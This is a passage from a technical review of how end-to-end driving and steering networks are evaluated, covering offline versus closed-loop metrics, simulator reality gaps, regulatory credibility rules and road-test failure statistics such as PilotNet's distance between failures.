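| Squared error | Forward camera, demonstrator disturbed | 0.54 |
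| Squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
| Left, straight or right | Forward camera | 0.65 |
| Relative error | Forward camera | 0.64 |

The fifth measure sorts each steering angle into left, straight or right and counts how often the result differs from the demonstrator's. The sixth counts the frames in which the error exceeds a fixed fraction of the demonstrator's own angle, so it allows larger errors in sharp turns than on straight roads.

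A correlation of 0.39 means that squared error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success, and 0.77 means about 59%. Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula. The two extra cameras pointed 30° to the left and right, so their views resembled those from a car facing the wrong way. These views test the reaction that ordinary recordings leave out.

One result counts against the simple view that constant errors do more harm than alternating ones. Codevilla and colleagues summed the signed errors over successive frames, weighted by speed, so that a constant bias would grow and alternating errors would cancel. This measure predicted driving no better than the plain absolute error. They call the result surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps most of the networks corrected small biases by themselves, and something else separated those that drove well from those that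 drove badly.

Two of their networks suggest what that might be. They had similar offline errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The clearest difference in the recordings was one brief, large error in a turn, much like that of the third network above. Vu and colleagues found a milder mismatch with a small physical car, where the model that copied the expert most closely did not track the lane best.

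Each correlation covers only the better half of the networks by that offline measure, which tends to lower the correlation. A success rate measured over 25 trips can also easily be off by 10 percentage points. But this noise affects every row of the table, so it doesn't explain the gap between 0.39 and 0.77.

In 12 comparisons between networks, the network with the lowest squared error was also the best driver 6 times, while the one with the lowest relative error was the best driver 10 times.

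### A qualified defence of offline tests

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined in *DriveE2E* whether offline tests are worthless. They selected 800 traffic scenes from over 100 hours of roadside video at 15 intersections in Beijing, and rebuilt the intersections in the CARLA simulator. They then trained five models on half the scenes and tested them on other scenes, offline and in closed loop.

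| Model | Average displacement error | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% |
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% |

AD-MLP uses only the car's own motion as input, with no images. It had scored very well offline on nuScenes, an older, widely used dataset of mostly straightforward driving, but it came last in both tests at these intersections. Yu and colleagues conclude that offline tests are still somewhat useful when the recorded scenes are varied and difficult.

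The table supports using error on recorded driving to tell terrible models from decent ones, but not to choose among the decent ones, because the three best models rank in nearly the opposite order by trips completed. VAD had the lowest error, but UniAD completed a third more trips.

### More offline training and more failures

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) found the same problem within a single model. The team adapted openpilot's lane-keeping model to drive whole routes and came third in a driving competition that NVIDIA ran in the AlpaSim simulator. Their main test has 433 scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m or more from the route corridor. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the car gets.

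Training offline for longer was one of several ways tried during development to rely more heavily on recordings of human driving. It gave the best displacement error of its family, but of four such variants, which each added between 3 and 18 at-fault failures, it added the most. The evidence is limited because the comparison used earlier versions of the model and mostly a subset of 281 scenes, and the difference in overall score was within the noise. Still, in this comparison displacement error improved while the number of serious failures rose.

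Training on states the model reached by itself had a much clearer effect. It raised the score from 0.77 after offline training to 0.91, and cut the number of scenes that ended off the road or off the route from 56 to 16. Front collisions stayed at 15, so nearly all of the improvement was in steering.

### Different states, several right answers and traffic that cannot react

A driving network can have a low error on recorded driving and still drive badly, mainly because its errors compound and take the car to places the human driver never visited. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, checked whether artificial images could be to blame instead. They tested three models offline on real images and on reconstructions of the same scenes, and the displacement errors were very close. The images alone therefore could not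 explain why UniAD's error grew much larger when it drove through the reconstructed scenes by itself.

A second reason is that there is often more than one good way to drive, and a recording shows only one of them. Suppose a box lies on a wide, empty road and the human passes it 1.5 m to the left. A plan that passes 1.5 m to the right is 3 m from the human's path at that point. A plan that drives straight into the box is only 1.5 m away, so it has the lower error.

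Displacement error also combines steering and speed errors. A plan that follows the human's path exactly, but at 18 m/s instead of 20 m/s, is 8 m behind after four seconds. A plan that ends 0.8 m to the side has a tenth of that error, even though it puts a wheel on the line.

In HUGSIM, another simulator built from recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues found that the model VaVAM planned paths closer to the human's in drives that ended in a collision than in drives it completed. The median distance from the human's path was 1.2 m in the collision drives and 2.0 m in the completed ones. One possible reason is that HUGSIM inserts vehicles that were not there when the human drove, so the human's path may lead straight into them.

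Their smoothing also shows that displacement error is a poor measure of whether a car can follow a plan. The smoothing changed the average displacement error by about 3 cm. It moved UniAD's plans slightly further from the human's path, yet UniAD's driving score rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

Finally, recorded traffic cannot react to what the network does. If the network merges a second earlier than the human did, a real driver behind might brake, but the recorded one drives on, so an offline test cannot show whether the merge would have worked. Many closed-loop tests share this weakness, including AlpaSim's competition and DriveE2E, where the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. In these tests, a car that stops correctly and then sets off late can be hit from behind by a vehicle whose real driver would have waited.

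This last cause may matter less for ranking models than it seems. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that the correlation between offline and closed-loop scores hardly changed when the replayed vehicles in the closed-loop simulator were replaced with ones that react.

### NAVSIM's intermediate scores

The NAVSIM benchmark is designed to keep the convenience of recorded driving without rewarding a model merely for resembling the human driver. The model receives one real recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model gets no new images during those four seconds, so the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes NAVSIM as an offline test with measures taken from simulation.

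The score of a plan is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, ½ if it hits only a static object and 0 if it causes a collision with another road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close in time to a collision, C is 1 if the ride is comfortable, and EP measures progress from 0 to 1. A plan that breaks no rule and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12 = 0.92. If it leaves the drivable area, it scores 0. Passing the box on the other side does not lower the score, but driving into it lowers the score by at least half.

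*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which adds a test of recovery. Before testing, a program renders images from places up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver was four seconds after the start. The model plans again from each of these places. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by a weighted average of the new plans' scores, with the most weight on plans that start nearest to where the first plan ended. A model that scores 0.9 from the human's position but averages 0.5 from the displaced ones gets 0.45.

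Cao and colleagues compared the scores of 83 planners with their results in an eight-second closed-loop simulation. The two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in those results and a single-stage score for about 70%, while displacement error showed almost no relationship to them. This is still limited evidence about camera-based steering, because the planners received exact positions for everything around them, not images. The comparison also left out the score's lane-keeping term, which the closed-loop simulator did not support. Ten of the 83 planners simply hold a constant motion, and including them widened the range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

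According to *NAVSIM*, the original score agreed better with closed-loop results when the closed-loop drives lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as one would expect if errors compound.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for models that drive from sensor data. Across eight models, NAVSIM scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. For displacement error, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 with Bench2Drive scores across seven models, but the figures in its table give −0.14. Seven models are too few to distinguish either of these two correlations from zero.

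Even with a correlation of 0.90, some models rank differently on the two benchmarks. SafeDrive had the best collision and drivable-area scores on NAVSIM and ranked third overall, but it ranked fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but that explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the scoring rules behind these results count slowness separately.

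### The simple turn

A model can also score well on NAVSIM and still fail to turn at junctions. In a study of 269 ordinary left and right turns, Gao and colleagues selected the 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human turned by at least 30° within four seconds. Four leading models planned the turn successfully in 86% to 95% of these samples. In three closed-loop simulators, the same models passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, while replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%.

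In about half of the NAVSIM samples, the car is already turning when the test begins, and the models only have to continue the turn. They did so at least 99% of the time, including a version given no route information. At the start of a turn, a plan that goes straight rarely leaves the drivable area within four seconds, so it scores almost as well as one that turns. Removing the route information lowered one model's NAVSIM score by less than half a point, but its success rate on closed-loop turns fell by 7 to 29 percentage points.

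Even with its displaced images, NAVSIM's second version never tests the model on a view that the model's own plan produced, such as the view from a car that points a few degrees wrong halfway through a junction. The displaced images show the scene from positions near the human driver's, and each starting point takes its heading and recent motion from a real human drive.

The openpilot adaptation sets NAVSIM scores, here on a scale of 100, beside scores from two closed-loop simulators that run from 0 to 1.

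| Model | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| garage | 88.6 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The best model on NAVSIM ranks fourth on both AlpaSim and HUGSIM. But part of garage and Lao Siji's lead on AlpaSim comes from familiarity, because only those two models had trained in it. On HUGSIM, where neither had trained, they only match WA-JEPA.

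### How closed-loop scores can mislead

In the HUGSIM column, WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46, yet in the turn study WA-JEPA passed 68% of HUGSIM's turns and garage 51%. Gao and colleagues found that the score mostly reflects how well a model handles scripted traffic, because 81% of the scenarios insert vehicles and some of these are scripted to steer into the car. A replay of the human drive, which cannot avoid the inserted vehicles, scores 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them.

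*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) found a more basic problem with Bench2Drive. Models such as UniAD and VAD output a path, and the benchmark's default controller turns it into steering. But the controller also computes the angle toward the next point on the route, and uses that angle instead whenever it is smaller than the angle from the model's path or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios it replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames, so the car kept to the route even when the model would have drifted off it.

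The team removed this override and tested both models again on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and it no longer completed any route successfully. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.4 to 52.5. A control program that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered toward the route scored 48.6, only slightly less than either model under the default settings.

Ten routes is a small sample, but a run on all 220 routes supports the same conclusion. With the override removed and the route points spaced as in the training data, UniAD scored 37.6 and VAD 46.2. In earlier published results, UniAD led by 45.8 to 42.4. The fault affects only models that pass their path to the default controller, which were two of the eight that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined. UniAD was already last among the eight models in the NAVSIM comparison, so the correlation of 0.90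 would still hold after this correction.

Bench2Drive's comfort score was worse still, because it was calculated one second at a time and programming errors made nearly all real driving count as uncomfortable. A car that stood still passed every second. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary, and the two models that got stuck most often scored as the most comfortable. Fixing the errors and scoring each stretch of road instead of each second reduced the correlation to 0.06.

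A closed-loop score also reflects the whole system, not only the network. In the openpilot adaptation, a set of rules adjusts the speed along the planned path. Removing the rules lowered the AlpaSim score by 0.12 but made no measurable difference to the turns passed. Evaluating steering therefore requires looking at steering failures separately, even in closed loop.

### What offline tests remain good for

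Offline tests are fast and repeatable, and they use real camera images. They can process recorded frames in parallel, while a closed-loop test has to run the frames of a drive in order. In DriveE2E, a closed-loop test took between 30 and 104 seconds per scene. Offline tests are therefore a sensible way to find broken software and discard hopeless models before spending time on a simulator.

Tests on recorded driving reveal more when engineers choose the recordings carefully. The 2018 results support including views from a badly placed car and reporting turns separately. Codevilla and colleagues also tested three existing networks on real dashboard videos, with a choice of accelerating, braking, turning left or turning right. All three were correct about 90% of the time on straight driving, but only 32% to 51% of the time in turns. An average over all frames largely hides that difference,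 because most driving is straight.

Offline error is also more trustworthy for comparing versions of one design than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite work by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that among models of one design, offline error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as data and computing power grew. The relationship did not hold across different designs. The openpilot adaptation suggests that it can also fail within one design, at least when engineers lower the error by training longer on the same recordings.

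## How far simulation results carry over to a real car

A closed-loop test exposes steering errors that an offline test misses, but researchers run most closed-loop tests in simulators. A system can behave differently in simulation than in a physical car, and researchers call this difference the reality gap.

### The four parts of the reality gap

- **Sensing**: simulated camera images and LiDAR distances differ from real ones. Researchers measure this by recording the same scene from the same position in both worlds and comparing the pixels or distances.
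- **Vehicle response**: the simulated car moves differently from the real one. To measure this, engineers send both cars identical commands and compare their speeds, braking distances and turning circles.
- **Timing**: a real car takes time to process an image and turn its wheels. Engineers can time-stamp images and commands, or command a sudden steering change and time the wheels.
- **Traffic**: simulated road users behave differently from real ones. Researchers can compare simulated speeds, following distances and reactions with recorded ones, but a recording shows only how drivers responded to what the original car did.

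Even a small delay in steering can take a car out of the middle of its lane. Suppose a car enters the bend of 200 m radius at 20 m/s and its wheels respond 0.2 seconds late, leaving its heading 1.1° off. If the network then holds exactly the right steering angle, the car still drifts outward at 0.4 m/s and touches the lane line about two seconds later. In a simulator with instant steering, the same commands would keep it in the middle of the lane.

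The four parts together make the car take a different path. One measure of the difference between the two paths is the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back.

### Same numbers, same ranking, same failures

People who say that a simulator "matches reality" may mean that it gives roughly the same numbers as a real test, that it ranks systems in the same order, or that it finds the failures a real car would have. A simulator can do any one of these without doing the others. The table below uses invented numbers to show how many of 100 tests two controllers fail.

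| What carries over | A, real | A, simulated | B, real | B, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Ranking only | 20 | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| Failures only | 10 | 40 | 15 | 30 |

In the top two rows, the simulated failures happen in different tests from the real ones. In the bottom row, the simulator reproduces every real failure but adds many false ones, which makes the better controller look worse.

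A simulator is accurate enough for choosing between two versions of a network if it ranks them in the same order as real driving would. Engineers looking for faults to repair need it to produce the failures that would also happen in the real car. The simulated crash rate has to be accurate only if someone wants to use it to estimate the real one.

### A small car and its digital copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car with a simulated copy on an 11 m track. They trained each of three steering network designs, including NVIDIA's from 2016, once on human driving in the simulator and once on human driving of the real car. The study therefore compares pairs of similar networks, not the same trained network in simulation and on the real car.

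In normal driving, all six networks completed 50 laps. The distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and the real world, but those of lateral position were not. The real car's path was less smooth, with sharper and more frequent corrections. Paths can differ even when the distributions of steering angles match, because the same angles in a different order take a car along a different path.

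The team then distorted the camera images in 95 ways, such as with blur, fog or changes in brightness, and ran one lap for each. They scored each lap from 0, if the car stayed on the track, to 15, if it left the track for good in the first of five sectors.

| Network | Average severity, simulated | Average severity, real | Laps without failure, simulated | Laps without failure, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
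| NVIDIA 2016 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 38 of 95 | 29 of 95 |
| Chauffeur | 6.9 | 8.9 | 32 of 95 | 27 of 95 |
| Epoch | 9.2 | 9.4 | 18 of 95 | 23 of 95 |

The three networks ranked in the same order overall in simulation and on the real car, but the numbers differed. Of the 285 individual tests, 58% had the same severity in both settings, 27% were worse on the real car and 15% were worse in simulation. The ranking also changed for some kinds of distortion. With changes to brightness, contrast and colour, Epoch was the worst of the three in simulation and the best on the real car, although this comparison rests on only 15 laps per network.

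For another kind of disturbance, simulation overstated the failures. When the team added patterns computed to mislead each network, Chauffeur left the simulated track in 8 of 12 tests but never left the real track.

The real car failed 25 of the 86 distorted-image tests that the simulated car had passed. Stocco and colleagues tried to predict which of the 86 tests were worth repeating on the real car. They measured how much each network's steering varied in simulation when they randomly switched off parts of the network, and selected the tests where it varied more than the median. This avoided 44 of the 86 physical tests but missed 4 of the 21 severe failures. The paper reports this loss as 5%, which is a share of all 86 tests, but it is 19% of the severe failures.

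### Warped replay of recorded video

The simulator that Bojarski and colleagues used in 2016 started from real video and worked in a loop:

1. The program warps a recorded frame so that it looks roughly as it would from the simulated car's position.
2. The network receives the warped frame and returns a steering command.
3. A vehicle model computes the car's new position and heading.
4. The program moves on to the next recorded frame and repeats the process.

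The team first marked the lane centre for each frame by hand, because human drivers do not always keep to it.

Near the recorded path, the method leaves only a small sensing gap because the images are real, but the gap grows as the car moves away. For example, if the simulated car is 1 m to the left of the recorded one and a pole stands 10 m ahead, the whole pole should shift by about 5.7° in the picture. NVIDIA's flat-ground warping moved the foot of the pole correctly but left everything above the horizon where it was, so the pole looked bent.

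Goff and colleagues at comma.ai use a better version, which estimates the distance to every point in the picture. It still has to fill in whatever the original camera did not capture, and it renders reflections and night lighting incorrectly. They typically keep the simulated car within 4 m of the recorded position. That is ample for lane keeping but very little for speed control, since a car driving 2 m/s slower than the recorded one falls 4 m behind in two seconds.

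Vehicle response and timing depend entirely on the vehicle model. Other traffic repeats its recorded movements and cannot react.

### Game engines

In a game-engine simulator such as CARLA, designers build the roads, buildings and vehicles as three-dimensional models. At each step, the engine draws the view from the car's current position, the network returns a command, and a physics program moves the car. Software also controls the other road users, so they can react to the car.

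The simulator's camera images are equally good wherever the car goes, but they are all artificial, so the gap between simulated and real sensing is large everywhere. Engineers can reduce the gaps in vehicle response and timing by measuring the real car and copying the values into the simulator.

In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) copied a full-size car's largest steering angle and its steering delay into the CARLA simulator. They trained ten models in CARLA by reinforcement learning, not imitation, and made more than 400 drives over nine real routes at 15 to 30 km/h. The models controlled only the steering. The score was the share of the distance the car covered without the safety driver taking over.

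Among the models that drove decently, simulation scores predicted real-world scores poorly. One reason may be that the real roads had other cars and pedestrians, while the simulated ones had none. The safety driver took over whenever a situation looked risky, so some takeovers happened in situations that the simulation never tested.

An offline measure predicted real driving better than the simulation did. For seven of the routes, the team recorded a human drive and compared each model's steering with the human's, frame by frame. Models with a smaller error tended to drive further without a takeover, although the paper calls the result "statistically rather weak". The offline test may have done better because it used real images of those roads and so had no sensing gap. The closed-loop simulation let errors compound, but it used artificial images.

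A harder simulated test might have better predicted how the models would drive the real car. A model trained with little variety in weather and image quality was easier to train but performed worst of the ten on the real car. Its weakness had already shown in simulation, in a town and weather left out of its training.

A simulator can reproduce a real failure without anyone noticing if its scoring rule is wrong. On one bend, the simulator rewarded the car for following a route that cut across a kerb. The model learned to drive over the kerb, and the real car did the same. The team noticed the problem only then, because the simulator had scored the behaviour as correct.

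### Scenes reconstructed from driving logs

AlpaSim and HUGSIM combine features of the two earlier types. A program adjusts a three-dimensional model of a place until it reproduces the images from a recorded drive. The program can then draw the scene from other positions as the network steers.

This keeps the real road's appearance and allows larger deviations than warping does. But the original cameras hardly saw some surfaces, such as the far side of a parked van, so images still get worse away from the recorded path. In the AlpaSim tests by Gao and colleagues, other road users also replay their recorded movements.

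A simulator can produce realistic images but an unrealistic vehicle response. In AlpaSim, the controller that follows the planned path had no penalty on steering. When a plan required more braking than the brakes could supply, the controller steered instead and spun the car. Gao and colleagues saw this in 32 of 433 scenes when they passed on their model's plan unchanged, and an engineer who looked only at the score would have blamed the network.

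Several driving models also ranked differently in the two simulators. If both simulators are meant to represent ordinary driving, the ranking in at least one of them must differ from how those models would rank on real roads.

### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, here by generating the next camera image. The version by Goff and colleagues contains up to a billion parameters, and they trained it on as many as 400,000 one-minute recordings. A simulated drive works like this:

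1. The world model receives two seconds of recorded video and the car's positions. It also receives one second of video from later in the same drive, as a target to head toward.
2. The driving policy returns a desired curvature and acceleration.
3. A vehicle model turns these into the car's next position. During training, it varies effects such as steering delay and wind.
4. The world model generates an image for that position and adds it to the video, and the policy responds to the new image.

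In principle, this can narrow both the sensing gap and the traffic gap, because the network can learn from recordings how light changes and how other drivers react. But it may also generate something false. Each image depends on the earlier ones, so errors can build up during a drive, and the team had to train the model on deliberately corrupted images to limit this buildup.

The generated video may also fail to follow the car's commanded motion. The team commanded smooth sideways shifts of 0.5 m in 1,500 simulated drives and used another network to estimate the car's position from the images. The car in the video moved in the right direction, but less than commanded. The target video may contribute by pulling the scene back toward the recorded path. In a hypothetical case where the car is 0.5 m off its line but the image shows it only 0.4 m off, the policy reacts to a smaller error than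 the real one.

Goff and colleagues tested their policies in MetaDrive, a separate simulator with game-style graphics, so a policy could not pass just by exploiting flaws in the simulator it was trained in.

| Training | Offline error | Lane-centre tests passed | Lane changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Warped replay | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
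| World model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

In a road trial, 500 openpilot users tested the two policies that had been trained in simulation, making 47,047 trips with the warped-replay policy and 40,026 with the world-model policy. Drivers used the world-model policy for 52% of the distance.

The road trial is good evidence that a policy can learn useful steering in a simulator, but much weaker evidence that the simulator can be used to test policies. To show that, the team would have had to use the simulator to predict something, such as how often each policy drifts out of its lane, and compare the prediction with results on the road. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) similarly distinguishes world models that train one particular policy from those that serve as reusable test tools.

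Other companies also train policies in world models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios in closed-loop simulation after such training, but these results do not show how much driving would improve on a real road.

### Putting the real car in the loop

A vehicle-in-the-loop rig replaces the simulated car with a physical one:

1. The real car drives in an open space while sensors track its position.
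2. A simulator places a virtual car at the same position and draws what its camera would record.
3. The network receives that image, and its command steers the real car.

This removes the gap in vehicle response but leaves the sensing gap. Mixed reality also reduces the sensing gap by using the real camera image and drawing only selected objects, such as obstacles, into it.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared both methods with ordinary simulation and real driving, using a small car. When the researchers sent identical steering commands to the real and simulated cars, the real car's left turns had an average radius of 1.79 m, which was 0.81 m wider than the simulated car's. For right turns the difference was only 0.16 m. The simulated radius therefore comes to 0.98 m in both directions, while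 the real car turned much less sharply to the left than to the right. The researchers suspect that the simulated car had been calibrated on right turns.

The vehicle-in-the-loop error was 0.00 m, as expected, because the rig uses the same physical car. This result confirms that the rig works but does not show how to build a better vehicle model.

The researchers then tested two driving systems. One was a camera-based neural network of NVIDIA's 2016 design, which they had trained on real images to follow the lane and steer around obstacles. The other detected obstacles with LiDAR and planned a path using conventional rules. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the lane.

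| System and course | Real | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

On the course with obstacles at a bend, simulation ranked the two systems in the wrong order. The camera network failed every simulated run but no real one. It also failed every run when a real car carried out its commands but the network still saw artificial images. The steering error of 0.81 m therefore cannot have been the main cause of the failures, which were probably due mainly to the artificial images.

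The LiDAR system's simulated sensor data was cleaner than real data, so the simulation did not reveal errors in obstacle detection. When the researchers gave the planner the true obstacle positions, it had no failures in eight real runs or eight simulated ones. The real failures therefore came from obstacle detection.

Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, which is encouraging, but the counts are small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16% to 84%. The car was also a small model on an indoor track without traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran both driving systems on the same workstation throughout, which kept timing differences small.

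Their design is useful because it changes one part of the gap between simulation and reality at a time. The one-tenth-scale tests by Musau and colleagues did not do this, because the physical track was also narrower. The drawback of their design is that every test still needs a real car and cannot run faster than real time.

### Using paired runs to reduce road testing

A simulator with the wrong numbers can still make road tests more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with n real drives and simulate each of them, which gives n pairs of results. They then simulate k further scenes for which they have no real result. The estimate of real performance is

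R − β × (S₁ − S₂)

Here R is the average result of the real drives, S₁ is the average simulated result for the same drives, and S₂ is the average simulated result for the further scenes. The factor β depends on how closely the simulated and real results vary together.

Suppose a car strays 0.50 m from the lane centre on average over 100 real drives. Simulations of these drives give 0.40 m, but simulations of 1,000 other scenes give 0.46 m. The real drives apparently happened to be on easier roads than usual. With β = 0.9, the corrected estimate is

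0.50 − 0.9 × (0.40 − 0.46) = 0.554 m

The simulated values are too low, but this doesn't matter if they are all too low by the same amount, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The simulator has to show correctly which scenes are harder, but it doesn't have to reproduce the size of the error.

If ρ is the correlation between the paired results, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate by

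1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

Luo and colleagues tested this on a full-size car, using an internal NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs scenes from logs. At intersections they had 138 pairs and 781 further simulated runs, and the correlation for the distance to the nearest vehicle was 0.995. The formula gives

1 − 0.990 × 781 / 919 = 0.16

The variance therefore falls by about 84%. The measured variances give a reduction of 82.9%, so the 138 real drives gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have without simulation. For the distance from the lane centre, a better measure of steering, the variance fell by 82% at intersections and 74% on curvy roads.

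This kind of simulator needs a recording of each scene. The recording can come from a human driver or an older version of the software, so the company doesn't have to drive all the roads again after each change.

The benefit depends almost entirely on how closely simulated and real results correlate. In the same paper, a four-legged robot's simulated and real tracking errors correlated at only 0.07, and 400 further simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. The correlation for cars may be very high partly because of the measure chosen, since a simulation rebuilt from a drive in dense traffic will nearly always have vehicles close by, however the network steers.

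The method also estimates averages, so it is poorly suited to rare failures. If none of the 138 real drives contains a crash, the real results do not vary, so β is zero and the estimated crash rate is zero regardless of the simulation results. The formula also assumes that the real and simulated scenes are random samples of the driving in question, but test teams often choose difficult scenes.

### What regulators require of a simulator

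The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). One part of an annex covers the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator and the programs around it. The regulation requires the manufacturer to:

- estimate the critical inputs by robust methods, such as repeated measurement
- give a distribution or confidence interval for critical parameters that it cannot determine exactly
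- quantify the uncertainty that comes from its modelling assumptions, where possible by comparing different models
- keep a "simulation handbook" with this evidence for as long as it uses the simulator

The manufacturer must also try to separate random variation from uncertainty that better knowledge could reduce. The approval authority may audit the documents or carry out physical tests. In the small-car study, repeated measurements of turns in both directions would have revealed the error in the left turning radius. But these clauses only require the manufacturer to state the uncertainty, and they set no maximum for it.

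Changing a validated simulator can also make it invalid. For virtual tests in vehicle approval generally, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires the manufacturer to report any change to the model or software that is likely to invalidate the validation report. The authority may then demand a new validation.

A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as UN Regulation 185. Manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver, has an annex on judging a simulator's credibility.

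A proposal for a parallel global technical regulation combines virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A June 2026 amendment on the same site would require manufacturers to document what each simulator covers and its limitations. The European Commission also proposed an explanation of the draft UN regulation under which assessors may run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, if those tests stay within what the simulator can do.

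Regulators have not yet agreed on how much error is acceptable when they extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop where uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels were among the points that still needed agreement.

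## Road testing, statistics and the argument for release

A simulator is only as credible as its agreement with real driving, so the case for releasing a learned steering controller eventually needs evidence from the road. NVIDIA's steering network is a useful example because its developers kept measuring it for years. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the network as it stood in mid-2020.

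### PilotNet's distance between failures

Unlike the 2016 version, the PilotNet of 2020 produced a path of 100 points spaced a metre apart, which a separate controller followed. Its training target had also changed from the path the human drove to the centre of the lane, which people marked by hand on the recordings. The later PilotNet is therefore no longer a pure case of imitation learning.

The team's main measure is the mean distance between failures. On the road, a failure is a moment when a human has to take over to avoid danger. Early versions averaged about 10 km between failures in the centre lane of the Garden State Parkway. The best version in 2020 averaged about 500 km on highways, using one front camera and no lidar, radar or maps. On a trip of about 1,300 km from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, a human had to take over once on the highway.

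These figures cover only divided highways, excluding the places where highways split or merge. An alert safety driver sat in the car on every test. The paper doesn't give the number of kilometres or takeovers behind the 500 km average. Its graph of progress over the years comes from NVIDIA's video-replay simulator, which counts a failure when a wheel touches the edge of the lane. A human might take over earlier, or might let the car brush the line beside an empty lane, so the simulated and real distances don't measure quite the same thing.

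Progress was also uneven. Making the controller follow the planned path more closely exposed faults in the network's paths. Then, in mid-2019, the distance between failures kept rising in simulation while driving on real roads became less stable. Like openpilot's policy, the network had learned a shortcut, inferring where the human driver had been from distortions in the warped images.

To detect this, the team recorded the same motorway twice, once with the human driving near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A sound network should keep to the middle in simulations made from either recording. If the human was 1 m off centre each time and the network ends up 0.5 m off on the same side, the network scores 50%. Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%. Those trained on lane centres scored below 5% and drove very well on the road.

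### What a clean record shows

Suppose failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then

e^(−r × n)

The chance of driving n miles without a failure falls to 5% when r × n is about 3, where r is the failure rate per mile. So after n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/n. A car with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure.

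The 2016 network drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway without an intervention. This gives an upper bound of 0.3 interventions per mile, so the network could still have needed one every 3.3 miles. To show that interventions happen no more than once every 10,000 miles, a car has to drive 30,000 miles without one.

Each failure raises the bound. The last column applies it to a drive of 1,300 km.

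| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Shortest average distance not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 434 km |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 274 km |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 206 km |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 168 km |

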